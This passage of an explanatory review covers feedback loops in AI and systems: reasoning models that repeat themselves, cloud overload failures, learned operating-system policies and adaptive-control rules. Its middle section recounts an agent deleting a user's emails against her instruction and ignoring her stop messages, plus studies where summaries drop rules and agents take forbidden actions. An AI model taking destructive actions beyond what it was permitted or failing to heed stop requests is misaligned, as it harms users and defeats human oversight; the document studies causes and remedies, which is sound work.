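In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) produced this effect on purpose. They trained a small model on walks through a graph, one in a thousand of which went back and forth endlessly. The model behaved normally at first, but the longer it went back and forth, the closer the probability of another return came to 1. In a model trained without those endless walks, the probability stayed roughly constant.

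In large models, attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, adds to the effect. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that attention concentrates on the start of the text and on the most recent tokens. Once repeats fill the recent text, they receive more attention, and the model assigns almost all the probability to a single next token. Its internal state is nearly identical at the same point in successive cycles. The researchers analysed only two models in this detail.

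Loops often start when a model can't find the next useful step. In the main experiment by Pipis and colleagues, the walk goes from a start point to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. At each point, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. The model easily learned to jump back but couldn't learn which branch was right. Spreading the 0.7 evenly over five branches gives each 0.14, so jumping back, at 0.3, is the most likely step. When the software always picked the most likely step, the walks mostly shuttled between start and junction, and about 5 per cent reached the goal, compared with the 20 per cent expected from choosing a branch at random.

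### How often reasoning models loop

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, loop more than ordinary chat models. Pipis and colleagues gave open models problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for school pupils, and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, a model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76 per cent of its answers, and a 32-billion-weight model of the same family looped in 37 per cent. A small model trained on a larger one's answers looped in 30 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the larger one. The same small model looped in 51 per cent of its answers to hard problems and 13 per cent of its answers to easy ones.

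Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes, and compared it with AIME problems from 2025:

| Model | Share of looping answers on LoopBench | On AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 56% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 3% |
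| Qwen3-14B | 27% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 5% | 0% |

The 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model in this table is the same one that looped in 37 per cent of its AIME answers at temperature 0. With some randomness it looped in 7 per cent, although the two studies also defined loops differently and used somewhat different problems. A loop rate is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature, loop definition and problem set used to measure it.

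Duan and colleagues found no significant link between model size and looping. In Pipis and colleagues' table, the looping rate falls with size in the DeepSeek family and stays flat in the Qwen3 family, so size probably helps in some families. This may explain why the two papers seem to disagree. The closed models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may loop less.

These tests are good evidence of self-sustaining loops, but none of them included a new message to the model during a loop, so they don't show whether a command could have broken one.

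Raising the temperature is the usual remedy, but it only partly works. On LoopBench, loops of repeated digits persisted even at temperature 1. In a version of the graph task whose training walks also explored wrong branches, the small model at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal 72 per cent of the time. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because the model still gives the useful step too little probability.

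Changing the training data worked better in another version of the task, where the walk tries branches at random until it finds the goal. A model trained on such walks kept returning to the same one or two branches at temperature 0 and succeeded in 44 per cent of cases. Pipis and colleagues then made the training walks slightly less likely to re-enter a branch. A model trained on these walks never repeated a branch and always succeeded. They have not shown that this works in full-sized reasoning models.

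### The OpenClaw inbox incident

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines an agent as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions it requests. An agent's working memory is still text, but that text also includes the results of its actions. A single user message may lead to dozens of actions.

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox against her instructions. The agent ran on her Mac mini under OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

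A screenshot Yue posted shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing deletion commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. In another screenshot, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she tells the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

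This account is self-reported, and outlets disagree about the damage. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) put the figure at more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

Yue's own explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces a long text with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction. This would explain why the deletions began, but not why the messages she sent during them had no effect. When she confronted the agent later, it replied, "I violated it. You're right to be upset." That reply is poor evidence about the cause, because a model can produce such an apology from the accusation alone.

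An instruction to an agent can lose its effect because the surrounding text dilutes it, because a summary drops it, or because the model doesn't receive it until the current action ends.

### Instructions diluted by a long text

Attention gives every earlier token a score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides by the total so that the shares add up to 1. The total grows with the text, so a token with the same score gets a smaller share. Suppose each token in a ten-token instruction scores 5 points higher than every other token, and so counts as much as 148 of them. Among 1,000 other tokens, the instruction gets 60 per cent of the attention, but among 100,000 it gets 1.5 per cent. Real models run many attention calculations in parallel and can learn sharper scores, so only tests can show how much attention an instruction loses in them.

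*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites a study by Gamage (2026) in which prohibitions became less effective as a conversation got longer. Gamage attributes this to diluted attention. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that models underuse material in the middle of a long text and perform worse as the input grows.

Dilution doesn't always lead to disobedience. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created Yue's situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b, which had tools to list, read and delete emails. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without permission while the original text was intact, even as that text grew to 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that models follow an instruction more reliably when it is close to the request it applies to. Repeating an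 instruction late in the text is therefore a reasonable precaution against dilution.

### Instructions dropped from a summary

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, usually starts when an agent's text approaches this limit. The model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out.

After compaction, the agent in the inbox experiment deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't. But after compaction the agent also received a message such as "continue", which it could have taken as permission. Chen avoided this problem by making the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Across seven models, the violation rate rose from 0 to 30 per cent with compaction.

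The summaries drop rules even when the model is told to keep them. Salle and colleagues asked leading models from early 2026 to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The prompt for each summary included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although few runs lasted that long. The software writes each summary from the one before, so a lost rule does not come back.

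Models differed widely in how many of the three rules their summaries omitted. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5. These omissions didn't explain why agents cheated in these runs, because the cheating began before the first summary.

Estimates of how many instructions survive summarization vary even more. In tests by Wang and colleagues, mostly with smaller open models, summaries kept 17 per cent of the instructions on average. Salle and colleagues found that 81 per cent survived in 44 real programming sessions. Wang and colleagues usually placed one instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, which is a harsh test, and the real sessions are a better guide to everyday use. In those sessions, summaries lost 6 per cent of the requests about what to build but 37 per cent of the instructions about what not to do or touch.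 Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without knowing what is forbidden.

Several remedies have measured results:

| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction in the first message after the summary (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with forbidden deletions | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
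| Keep a separate list of instructions and attach it to every summary (Wang and colleagues) | Correct choices between two actions | about 54% | 93–96% |
| Copy the rule word for word into the text after every summary (Chen) | Forbidden actions | 30% | 0% |
| Put the rule in the system message, which the software leaves out of compaction (Chen) | Increase in forbidden actions after compaction | 33–50 points | none |

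Repeating the instruction by hand was the least effective remedy, perhaps because the summary beside it could still describe the task as deleting emails. A small model compiled the separate list by reading each user message and picking out the lasting instructions. It caught more than 90 per cent of them without users having to mark anything as a rule.

Summarising earlier has mixed effects. On one set of agent records, summaries covering 10,000 tokens of text kept up to about 90 per cent of instructions, far more than summaries covering 100,000. But an agent that summarises every 10,000 tokens does so ten times as often as one that waits for 100,000, and each summary may lose a rule.

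### Messages that arrive during an action

A summary or list doesn't help if the model hasn't received the message. A message sent during an action can't reach the model until the next call to it, and the software may hold the message back until the whole task is finished. A script that deletes five emails a second can delete 200 in forty seconds without any call to the model, however clearly the user words the message.

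Yue's screenshot partly fits this explanation. One of the agent's commands included a comment about looping until everything old was cleared. But the agent issued several commands while she was writing, so the model probably ran more than once after her first message. Either the software kept her messages from the model, or the model received them and the rest of the text outweighed them. Engineers could tell which from a log of the exact text sent to the model at each call. Neither explanation requires the model to have resisted being stopped in order to pursue a goal.

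The compaction experiments tested rules that users gave in advance, so they didn't measure how often a stop message sent during a task works. Software can check for new messages before every action and limit how much a single action may do. In Yue's case, the stop that worked came from outside the agent's software and didn't depend on the model reading anything.

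## Learned policies and overload loops in operating systems and cloud services

Yue killed a process through the operating system, the software that divides a computer's processor time, memory and storage among programs. Most of its decisions follow fixed rules. Linux still schedules processor time with an algorithm first proposed in 1995, according to *LDOS*, a SIGOPS article by researchers who want to replace such rules with learned policies. Cloud platforms make similar decisions, such as how many servers to give a service and which requests to accept.

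A learned policy in an operating system or cloud service works in a feedback loop, like the controllers described earlier. Servers can also enter overload loops that involve no learning, and those loops have caused the best-documented failures.

### What learned policies read and change

Cloud companies run small management programs, called agents, on every server, next to the customers' virtual machines (software computers that share one physical machine). Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, counted 77 such agents on the servers of Microsoft's cloud, Azure. They judged that 27 of them could benefit from learning on the server while they run, but none did so at the time. SOL is their framework for building agents that learn safely. They used it for the first three policies in this table, and the other two come from earlier research:

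| Policy | What it reads | What it changes | How often it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | Instructions completed per second | Processor speed | Every second |
| SmartHarvest | Processor use, sampled every 50 microseconds | How many idle processor cores it lends to another virtual machine | Every 25 milliseconds |
| SmartMemory | Which parts of memory programs have touched | How often it scans memory, and what it moves to slower memory | Every 38 seconds |
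| ESP | Run times and performance counters | The scheduling of applications | For every application |
| LinnOS | Recent delays and queue lengths of a storage drive | Whether it sends a request to the drive or turns it away | For every request |

A learned autoscaler does similar work for a whole service. It reads the request rate and the delays, and changes the number of servers.

SmartHarvest has to learn on the server because it forecasts only 25 milliseconds ahead, and a model trained on records from a central store would always be out of date. The agent therefore runs both the control loop and the learning loop while it works, as an adaptive autopilot does.

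### How an overload outlasts its cause

Engineers call the event that starts a metastable failure the trigger, and the feedback that keeps it going the sustaining effect. In the server simulation described earlier, the trigger was a surge of requests and the sustaining effect was the repeated requests that followed.

For example, a service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second, normally receive 800, and process them in order of arrival. A client that gets no answer within two seconds sends the request again, up to three attempts in all. Clients don't notify the server when they stop waiting, so it processes the abandoned attempts too.

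If traffic doubles to 1,600 requests a second for three seconds, the queue reaches 1,800 requests. The longest wait is 1.8 seconds, no client times out, and the queue clears nine seconds later. If the same burst lasts five seconds, the queue reaches 3,000 requests and the wait reaches three seconds. Clients begin to repeat their requests just after the burst ends. From then on, every attempt times out, so every client makes all three attempts. The offered load soon rises from the normal 800 requests a second to 2,400, and the server spends its full capacity answering requests that have already timed out.

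Operators can end this by load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that the rest succeed. They have to shed a lot. While every attempt fails, the offered load is three times the number of new requests, so new requests must fall below 1,000/3, or about 333 a second:

| New requests per second | Offered load while every attempt fails | Change in the queue per second |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2,400 | +1,400 |
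| 500 | 1,500 | +500 |
| 400 | 1,200 | +200 |
| 300 | 900 | −100 |
| 100 | 300 | −700 |

Halving the traffic from 800 to 400 new requests a second only slows the queue's growth, even though the server can normally handle 1,000. After a minute of collapse, the queue holds about 84,000 requests. Cutting traffic to 300 new requests a second brings the wait below two seconds in about 14 minutes, and cutting it to 100 does so in about two minutes. Clients then stop resending requests, and the service can handle 800 a second again.

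Restarting the server empties the queue at once, but in this example it fails at full load because clients resend the requests they lost. Requests keep arriving at 2,400 a second for two more seconds, which pushes the wait past two seconds and starts the loop again. Restarting works if operators also hold back traffic.

Retries can sustain this overload only because of the wasted work. If the server could reject every excess request immediately, without using any capacity, it would complete 1,000 useful requests a second. That is more than the 800 new ones arriving, so it would catch up however often clients retried. The limit of 333 applies because the long queue makes every attempt fail.

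Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this limit in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. The limit is the system's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply its load or shrink its capacity. At loads below the limit, the system always recovers once the trigger is gone. Above it, the system is vulnerable, meaning a large or long enough trigger can lock it into failure. Allowing only one retry would raise the limit in the example from 333 to 500.

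Operators run vulnerable systems on purpose because the alternative is expensive. The service in the example would have to leave two-thirds of its capacity idle to stay below 333. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90 per cent of requests lets the service take 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Its answers then time out, so the cache can't refill, and the overload continues even without retries.

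The trigger can also be a loss of capacity. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the load is 700 requests a second when background work temporarily cuts capacity from 1,000 to 600. Retries then double the load to 1,400, which is still too much after capacity returns to 1,000.

### Counting real failures

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave these failures a single framework, using simplified cases from Facebook. It argued that the pattern was common but gave no counts. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. The objection is fair, because aircraft engineers were dealing with self-sustaining oscillations by the early 1960s.

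Huang and colleagues supplied the counts. They read hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were of this type. Among the public cases:

| Feature | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Retries sustained the failure | More than 50% |
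| Engineers shed load to end it | More than 55% |
| An engineer's mistake or a hidden bug helped to trigger it | About 45% |
| A burst of load helped to trigger it | About 35% |
| There was more than one trigger | 45% |

Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Huang and colleagues also found that a database cluster running at only 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity recovered by itself, which fits their rule.

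At Twitter, garbage collection, the routine that frees unused memory, kept the loop going. A longer queue filled more memory, so garbage collection took more processor time, which slowed jobs and made the queue longer still. A test at peak load on a busy day started the loop, and the success rate stopped falling only after engineers shed enough load.

These counts show that metastable overload recurs in serious outages at very different companies. They don't measure how often an overload becomes metastable, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and Huang and colleagues had to use their own judgement where a report was vague.

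None of the sustaining effects that could be identified was a learned policy. This is weak evidence that learned policies are safe, because few of them could have caused such a failure. Azure's own server agents, for example, did not yet learn on the server.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, two copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's network addresses interfered with each other. The slower copy wrote an old plan over a newer one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the database with no address. The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They had restored all the addresses by 2:25 am.

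That removed the trigger, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, still couldn't start new ones. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical servers and holds a lease on each one, a temporary record it has to renew every few minutes. Renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours.

When the database came back, the manager tried to set up new leases across the whole fleet. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out, and each failure queued another attempt. AWS describes the result as congestive collapse, in which the manager could make no progress. This is the same loop as in the worked example, except that the repeated requests came from inside the system.

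Engineers had no established procedure for this state. After trying several other steps, they throttled incoming work at 4:14 am and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. By then, the collapse had continued for an hour and 49 minutes after its trigger was gone. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease. Based on the arithmetic of the restart, engineers probably needed both measures, but AWS doesn't report whether restarts alone would have failed.

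A second loop formed later that morning. New virtual machines went into service before they had received their network settings, so automatic health checks failed on healthy equipment. The results alternated between pass and fail, and the system kept removing capacity and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays caused automatic failovers that removed more capacity. At 9:36 am engineers switched off automatic failover, which resolved the connection errors. The outage ended at 2:20 pm.

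AWS describes ordinary automation and mentions no learned component. Its planned changes include limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover and limiting incoming work based on queue length. The queue-based limit starts shedding load before anyone has to diagnose a collapse.

### Why operators' commands fail in an overload

Operators' tools are often ordinary clients of the system they control, so they fail along with the other clients. In the worked example, an operator's instruction sent one minute into the collapse waits 84 seconds in the queue. A tool that times out after two seconds therefore reports a failure long before the server reads the instruction.

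In October 2025, AWS engineers identified the faulty address record at 12:38 am, but they had to repair internal tools before continuing the recovery, and the repairs took until 1:15. Running virtual machines kept working, but a server whose lease had expired could not change the state of its virtual machines until it got a new lease. An order to shut down or restart a virtual machine on such a server therefore depended on the lease manager, which later collapsed.

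A backup route can fail too. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but customers still couldn't open support cases because a subsystem for account data was returning incorrect responses that locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the support centre to bypass that subsystem if it failed to respond, but incorrect responses didn't trigger the bypass.

Restoring capacity can also depend on the overloaded system. Huang and colleagues describe a database cluster in which each restarted server had to get the data it had missed from servers that were already carrying its share of the load.

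Azure's learning agents run at lower priority than customers' work and under strict limits, such as 1 per cent of the processor, so a busy server can starve them of processor time. SOL therefore requires every agent to have a clean-up command that works whether the agent is running, has crashed or is hanging. For SmartHarvest, the command kills the agent and returns all borrowed cores. The command doesn't depend on the agent's response, and operators can use it without knowing how the agent works. It still needs a little processor time and access to the server.

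### How learning can add a loop

A learned policy can help sustain a shortage through the records it learns from. Suppose a customer's virtual machine is entitled to ten cores but uses only six during a quiet spell, so a model forecasts a need for six and lends out the other four. When the customer's need rises to eight, the virtual machine still has only six cores, so the log shows a use of six. This matches the forecast exactly, and training on the log reinforces it, so the shortage continues even though the quiet spell has ended.

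SmartHarvest has this weakness. When a virtual machine uses all its available cores, the data can't show whether it needed more, so SOL discards those readings. When Wang and colleagues left them in, the model consistently underestimated demand for cores, and 99th-percentile latency rose by as much as 40 per cent, compared with well under 10 per cent when the readings were discarded.

Discarding the readings stops the false confirmation, but evidence that the customer needs eight cores appears only when the agent gives cores back. When SOL has too few valid readings, it replaces the forecast with a cautious default. SmartHarvest then lends out fewer cores, so the next readings can show the real demand. Giving cores back in this way works like a test signal in adaptive control.

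Two policies can destabilise each other even if both work well alone. Suppose one sets processor speed and the other sets the number of servers, and each responds to excess delay by removing 1.2 times the excess. Alone, either policy multiplies the excess by −0.2 at each step, so the delay settles quickly. Together they remove 2.4 times the excess, which multiplies it by −1.4 at each step and makes it grow almost thirtyfold in ten steps. If each policy learned while the other was off, the problem does not appear in either set of training data.

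Linux already has uncoordinated policies. One of its routines merges identical pages of memory to save space, while another tries to keep memory close to the processor that uses it. SIGOPS reports that the first may put a merged page in the wrong place and slow programs down, but it does not report an oscillation. Both routines follow fixed rules. Learned policies that each use only their own measurements would be just as uncoordinated, and their responses could also change over time.

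Agents may also act on stale data. A busy server may give a low-priority agent too little processor time, so its information may be oldest when the load is highest. An agent that had lent out too many cores could in principle have too little processor time to take them back. Wang and colleagues tested a version of SmartHarvest that waited for its next forecast during a one-second delay, and it increased customers' latency by up to 30 per cent.

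### Safeguards and what they achieved

SOL runs each agent as two separate loops. The model loop collects data, learns, and makes forecasts that each have an expiry time. The action loop changes the server's settings. If no fresh forecast arrives in time, it takes a safe default action. SmartHarvest, for instance, returns all cores after waiting 100 milliseconds. SOL also checks each reading, the model's recent accuracy, and the effect on customers.

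Wang and colleagues tested these safeguards by creating faults on purpose:

| Fault | Measure | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock always picks the top speed for a program limited by its disk | Increase in power | 268% | 18% |
| SmartOverclock's forecast is 30 seconds late as a program goes idle | Increase in power | 36% | 3% |
| 5% of SmartOverclock's readings are impossible | Loss of performance | 17% | None |
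| Memory use shifts abruptly, which SmartMemory can't learn well | Time within the performance target | 66% | 90% |

The model keeps learning while SOL blocks its forecasts, and SmartOverclock still occasionally tries a random speed. The model can therefore gather the evidence it needs to return to service, unlike the delivery robot that never tried its better route again.

Checking only the final effect is too slow. With that check alone, SmartMemory took several minutes to correct one run of bad forecasts. Adding a check on the model's accuracy stopped SOL from using those forecasts in the first place. Good performance can also hide a broken model. When the researchers locked SmartOverclock at the top speed for a program that always benefits from it, the program ran well. The fault would have mattered only once the program's needs changed.

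These are large improvements, measured on one server with deliberately created faults. The experiments are good evidence that the checks contain those faults, but they don't show what happens when thousands of servers switch to their defaults at the same moment, or when several learning agents interact.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such checks, called guardrails, into the operating system. Each guardrail pairs a property that should hold with an action to take when it doesn't. The system can log the problem, retrain the model, replace it with a simple rule, or lower the priority of other tasks.

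Their main example is a guardrail for LinnOS, which uses a model to predict whether a storage drive will answer a request quickly. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often the model accepted a request that turned out to be slow. If the rate is above 5 per cent, the system returns to Linux's default policy. The published rule contains no condition for switching the model back on. This prevents flapping like that of the AWS health checks, but someone or something else has to decide when the model is ready to be used again.

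The rule also counts only errors on requests that the model accepted, so a model that rejected every request would pass. Retraining on accepted requests wouldn't correct this fault, because the log wouldn't show how quickly the drive would have answered the rejected ones. Saxena and colleagues propose another check, run every ten seconds, that the model outperforms the default policy, which could catch the fault. They call their experimental results preliminary and list interference between guardrails as an open problem. If one guardrail switches off a model and another reacts to the resulting slowdown, the guardrails become two more policies that respond to each other.

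Newer work tries to prevent bad decisions before a policy goes into service. SIGOPS describes Canopy and Galileo, both from 2026, which use formal verification and system models to give a learned policy feedback during training. They cover controllers for network congestion and for services made of many small programs. A third 2026 system, UNUM, gives several network controllers a shared representation of the system's state so that they work better together.

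The planned operating system behind these projects trains its policies offline, monitors them in service, and retrains them offline if they perform badly. If the training data come from machines that the policies have been running, the slow second loop remains, because the retrained model learns from data that the earlier policies influenced.

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) suggest having language models write policies as ordinary code, which engineers can read before they install it. Engineers could spot a missing limit on retries this way, but they would be less likely to discover that the code was chosen using measurements from servers that an earlier version of the code had left with too few cores.

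## Designing the learning rule to stay bounded

The guardrails proposed for operating systems check the learner's results without changing the learner. Control engineers have mostly changed the adaptation rule itself, adding terms that keep its settings from growing without bound. Each added term has a drawback, usually lower accuracy.

A single setting *k* is enough to compare them. Suppose its correct value is *k*₀, but the present signals provide no information about it. A disturbance leaves a constant error *e* of 0.1. The rule multiplies this error by a measured signal *w*, also 0.1, and by the adaptation gain γ, so d*k*/d*t* = γ*ew* = 0.01γ. Starting from *k* = 0, with γ = 1 except in the last row:

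| Change to the rule | d*k*/d*t* | *k* after 1,000 time units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01γ | 10 and rising |
| Dead zone, threshold 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.1 | γ(0.01 − σ*k*) | 0.1 |
| Error-scaled leakage, ν = 1 | γ(0.01 − ν*ek*) | 0.1 |
| Projection, limit 1 | 0.01γ until *k* = 1, then 0 | 1 |
| Normalisation | 0.01γ/(1 + *w*²) | 9.9 and rising |
| Added test signal | γ[0.01 − 0.1(*k* − *k*₀)] | *k*₀ + 0.1 |
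| Slower adaptation, γ = 0.1 | 0.01γ | 1 and rising |

### Ignoring small errors

With a dead zone of threshold *d*₀, the learner treats any error between −*d*₀ and *d*₀ as zero and reduces the size of larger errors by *d*₀. This prevents small disturbances from causing drift. The designer has to know how large the disturbances can get. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, the error of 0.1 would still count as 0.05, and *k* would drift at half speed.

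The learner also ignores genuine errors below the threshold. Tsakalis added a dead zone of 0.6 to the bursting simulation described earlier, in which the disturbance never exceeded 0.5. The bursts became much smaller, but tracking got worse in the phases with a strong command and no disturbance, with a peak error close to 2 for a command of 1. A dead zone also cannot rule out bursts if the plant changes while the signals are uninformative.

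### Leakage

Leakage, or sigma-modification, pulls the setting back towards zero at a rate proportional to its size:

d*k*/d*t* = γ(0.01 − σ*k*)

At σ = 0 there is no pull, and *k* grows without limit. At σ = 0.1, *k* rises to 0.1, where the pull of 0.1*k* equals the push of 0.01. A push twice as large would take *k* to 0.2. Any bounded push therefore gives a bounded setting, even if the designer doesn't know the size of the push.

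The price is a permanent bias. Suppose that the correct value is 2 and that the signals do provide some information, which pulls *k* towards 2 with strength *a*. Then d*k*/d*t* = γ[0.01 + *a*(2 − *k*) − σ*k*], and *k* settles as follows:

| Strength *a* of the pull towards 2 | *k* without leakage | *k* with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.001 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 0 | grows without limit | 0.1 |

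A learning rule with leakage drifts away from the right setting during quiet running, which is dangerous if the plant needs feedback to stay stable. Take the plant d*y*/d*t* = *y* + *u* with *u* = −*ky*, which is stable only when *k* is above 1, and the rule d*k*/d*t* = *y*². Without disturbances, *k* rises until *y* decays to 0 and then stays constant. With a leakage term of 0.1*k*, *k* sinks below 1 whenever *y* has been small for long enough, and *y* then grows until the rule raises *k* above 1 again. These bursts gradually shrink, but *y* settles at √0.1, or about 0.32, instead of 0.

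A bounded setting can also be too large to keep the loop stable. In the Rohrs experiment with a constant disturbance of 3, the loop became unstable once the strength of the learned feedback passed about 17. By the same slow-drift calculation as before, leakage with σ = 0.0001 would let the strength rise to about 28, well above that limit. The strength would stop at about 13 with σ = 0.001 and at 2.5 with σ = 0.1.

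Narendra and Annaswamy proposed scaling the leakage by the size of the error in 1987:

d*k*/d*t* = γ(*ew* − ν|*e*|*k*)

When the error is zero, the leakage is too, so accurate running no longer erases what the learner has found. But the learning and leakage terms now both shrink with the error, and they cancel when *k* reaches *w*/ν, which is 0.1 in the example. If the plant needs *k* = 2 and the signal stays at 0.1, *k* stops at 0.1 and the error remains. A smaller disturbance makes *k* take longer to reach this value but doesn't lower it.

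### Limits on the settings

Projection confines the settings to a chosen region. The ordinary rule applies inside the region, and at the boundary the learner discards any part of an update that points outwards. This prevents unlimited drift without biasing settings inside the region, but only if the designer knows where the correct values lie.

Projection does not prevent bursts if its limits permit unstable settings. Tsakalis's bursting learner had projection, but its limits of −4 and 4 included the unstable setting it drifted towards. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues say in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems* that, with the Rohrs plant, limits that are too wide can leave the system unstable and limits that are too tight can make it perform poorly.

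The controller that Dydek and colleagues designed for the X-15 uses a softer version. It pulls the settings towards zero only when their size passes a known limit, and the pull starts at zero and grows as the size increases further. In the single-setting example with a limit of 1, *k* would settle at about 1.1.

Two methods narrow the limits while the system runs. Tsakalis used the measurements and a known bound on the noise to rule out settings that could not have produced the data. In the simulation, this kept later bursts small, and the tracking error still went to zero once the disturbance was absent. But the method never discards old evidence, so its limits can be wrong if the plant changes. Noise above the assumed bound can also rule out every setting and force a restart.

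Rosa and colleagues remove settings that perform badly in use. In the Rohrs example, they let each of the two settings range from −50 to 50 in steps of 2. After each trial period, the software checks whether the recent inputs and outputs have shrunk by a set fraction, with an allowance for disturbances. If they haven't, it disqualifies that pair of settings. If every pair fails, it readmits them all with a longer trial and a larger allowance. In the simulation, it reached a stable pair after two disqualifications. The proof requires at least one permitted pair to be stable, and it doesn't rule out large swings during the search. A longer trial leaves a bad controller running for longer, but a short one can reject a good controller before it settles.

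### Signal size, test signals and speed

Normalisation corrects the MIT rule's sensitivity to large commands by dividing each update by a measure of signal size, such as 1 + *w*². In the earlier example, a command of 4 raised the learning gain to 1.6, past the limit of 1. Dividing by 1 + 4² reduces the gain to 0.09, and no command can raise it above 0.1. Normalisation also slows learning, by half at a command of 1. It does not stop drift, and Tsakalis's learner burst even though it used both normalisation and projection.

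Adding a test signal supplies the missing information. In the table it pulls *k* as strongly as the leakage does, but towards the correct value instead of zero. However, the signal has to move the plant. A disturbance of size *D* can hide a parameter error of roughly *D*/*w* behind signals of size *w*. With disturbances of 0.5 and signals of 0.1, an error of 5 can go unnoticed, and reducing that to 0.1 would take signals of size 5. Passengers are unlikely to accept an autopilot that keeps shaking the aircraft to learn about it. The Rohrs experiments also showed that a signal at the wrong frequency can destabilise the loop.

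A small γ keeps adaptation slower than the control loop, so the learner doesn't react to its own last adjustment. It also makes the learner slow to respond to sudden changes in the plant. In the example, a small γ only postpones the drift. With leakage, it delays reaching the final value but doesn't change that value.

None of these changes is safe for every plant, so practical designs combine several. The usual combination of normalisation and projection limits the damage, but preventing bursts also requires knowing, for example, the size of the disturbances or which settings are stable.

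### Not learning from the actuator's limits

An actuator at its limit produces an error that changing the settings cannot remove, but a learner that treats it as an ordinary error will keep changing them.

For example, suppose the plant is d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *u* and its actuator can deliver at most 1. The controller requests *u* = *kr* for a command *r*, the reference model is d*y*ₘ/d*t* = −*y*ₘ + *r*, and the correct setting is *k* = 1. The operator commands 3. The model's output rises to 3 but the plant's rises only to 1, so the error *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ settles at −2. Under the rule d*k*/d*t* = −0.1*er*, *k* climbs from 1 to about 6.4 in ten time units, with no effect on the plant. If the operator then commands 0.1, the controller requests 0.64, and the output falls from 1 towards 0.64, more than six times the command.

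Dydek and colleagues avoid this by estimating how much of the error the limit caused. The controller knows what it requested and what the actuator can deliver. In the example, the shortfall is −2, and a second model driven by it,

d*e*ₛ/d*t* = −*e*ₛ + (delivered − requested),

settles at *e*ₛ = −2. The learner then adapts only to *e* − *e*ₛ, which is zero, so *k* stays at 1.

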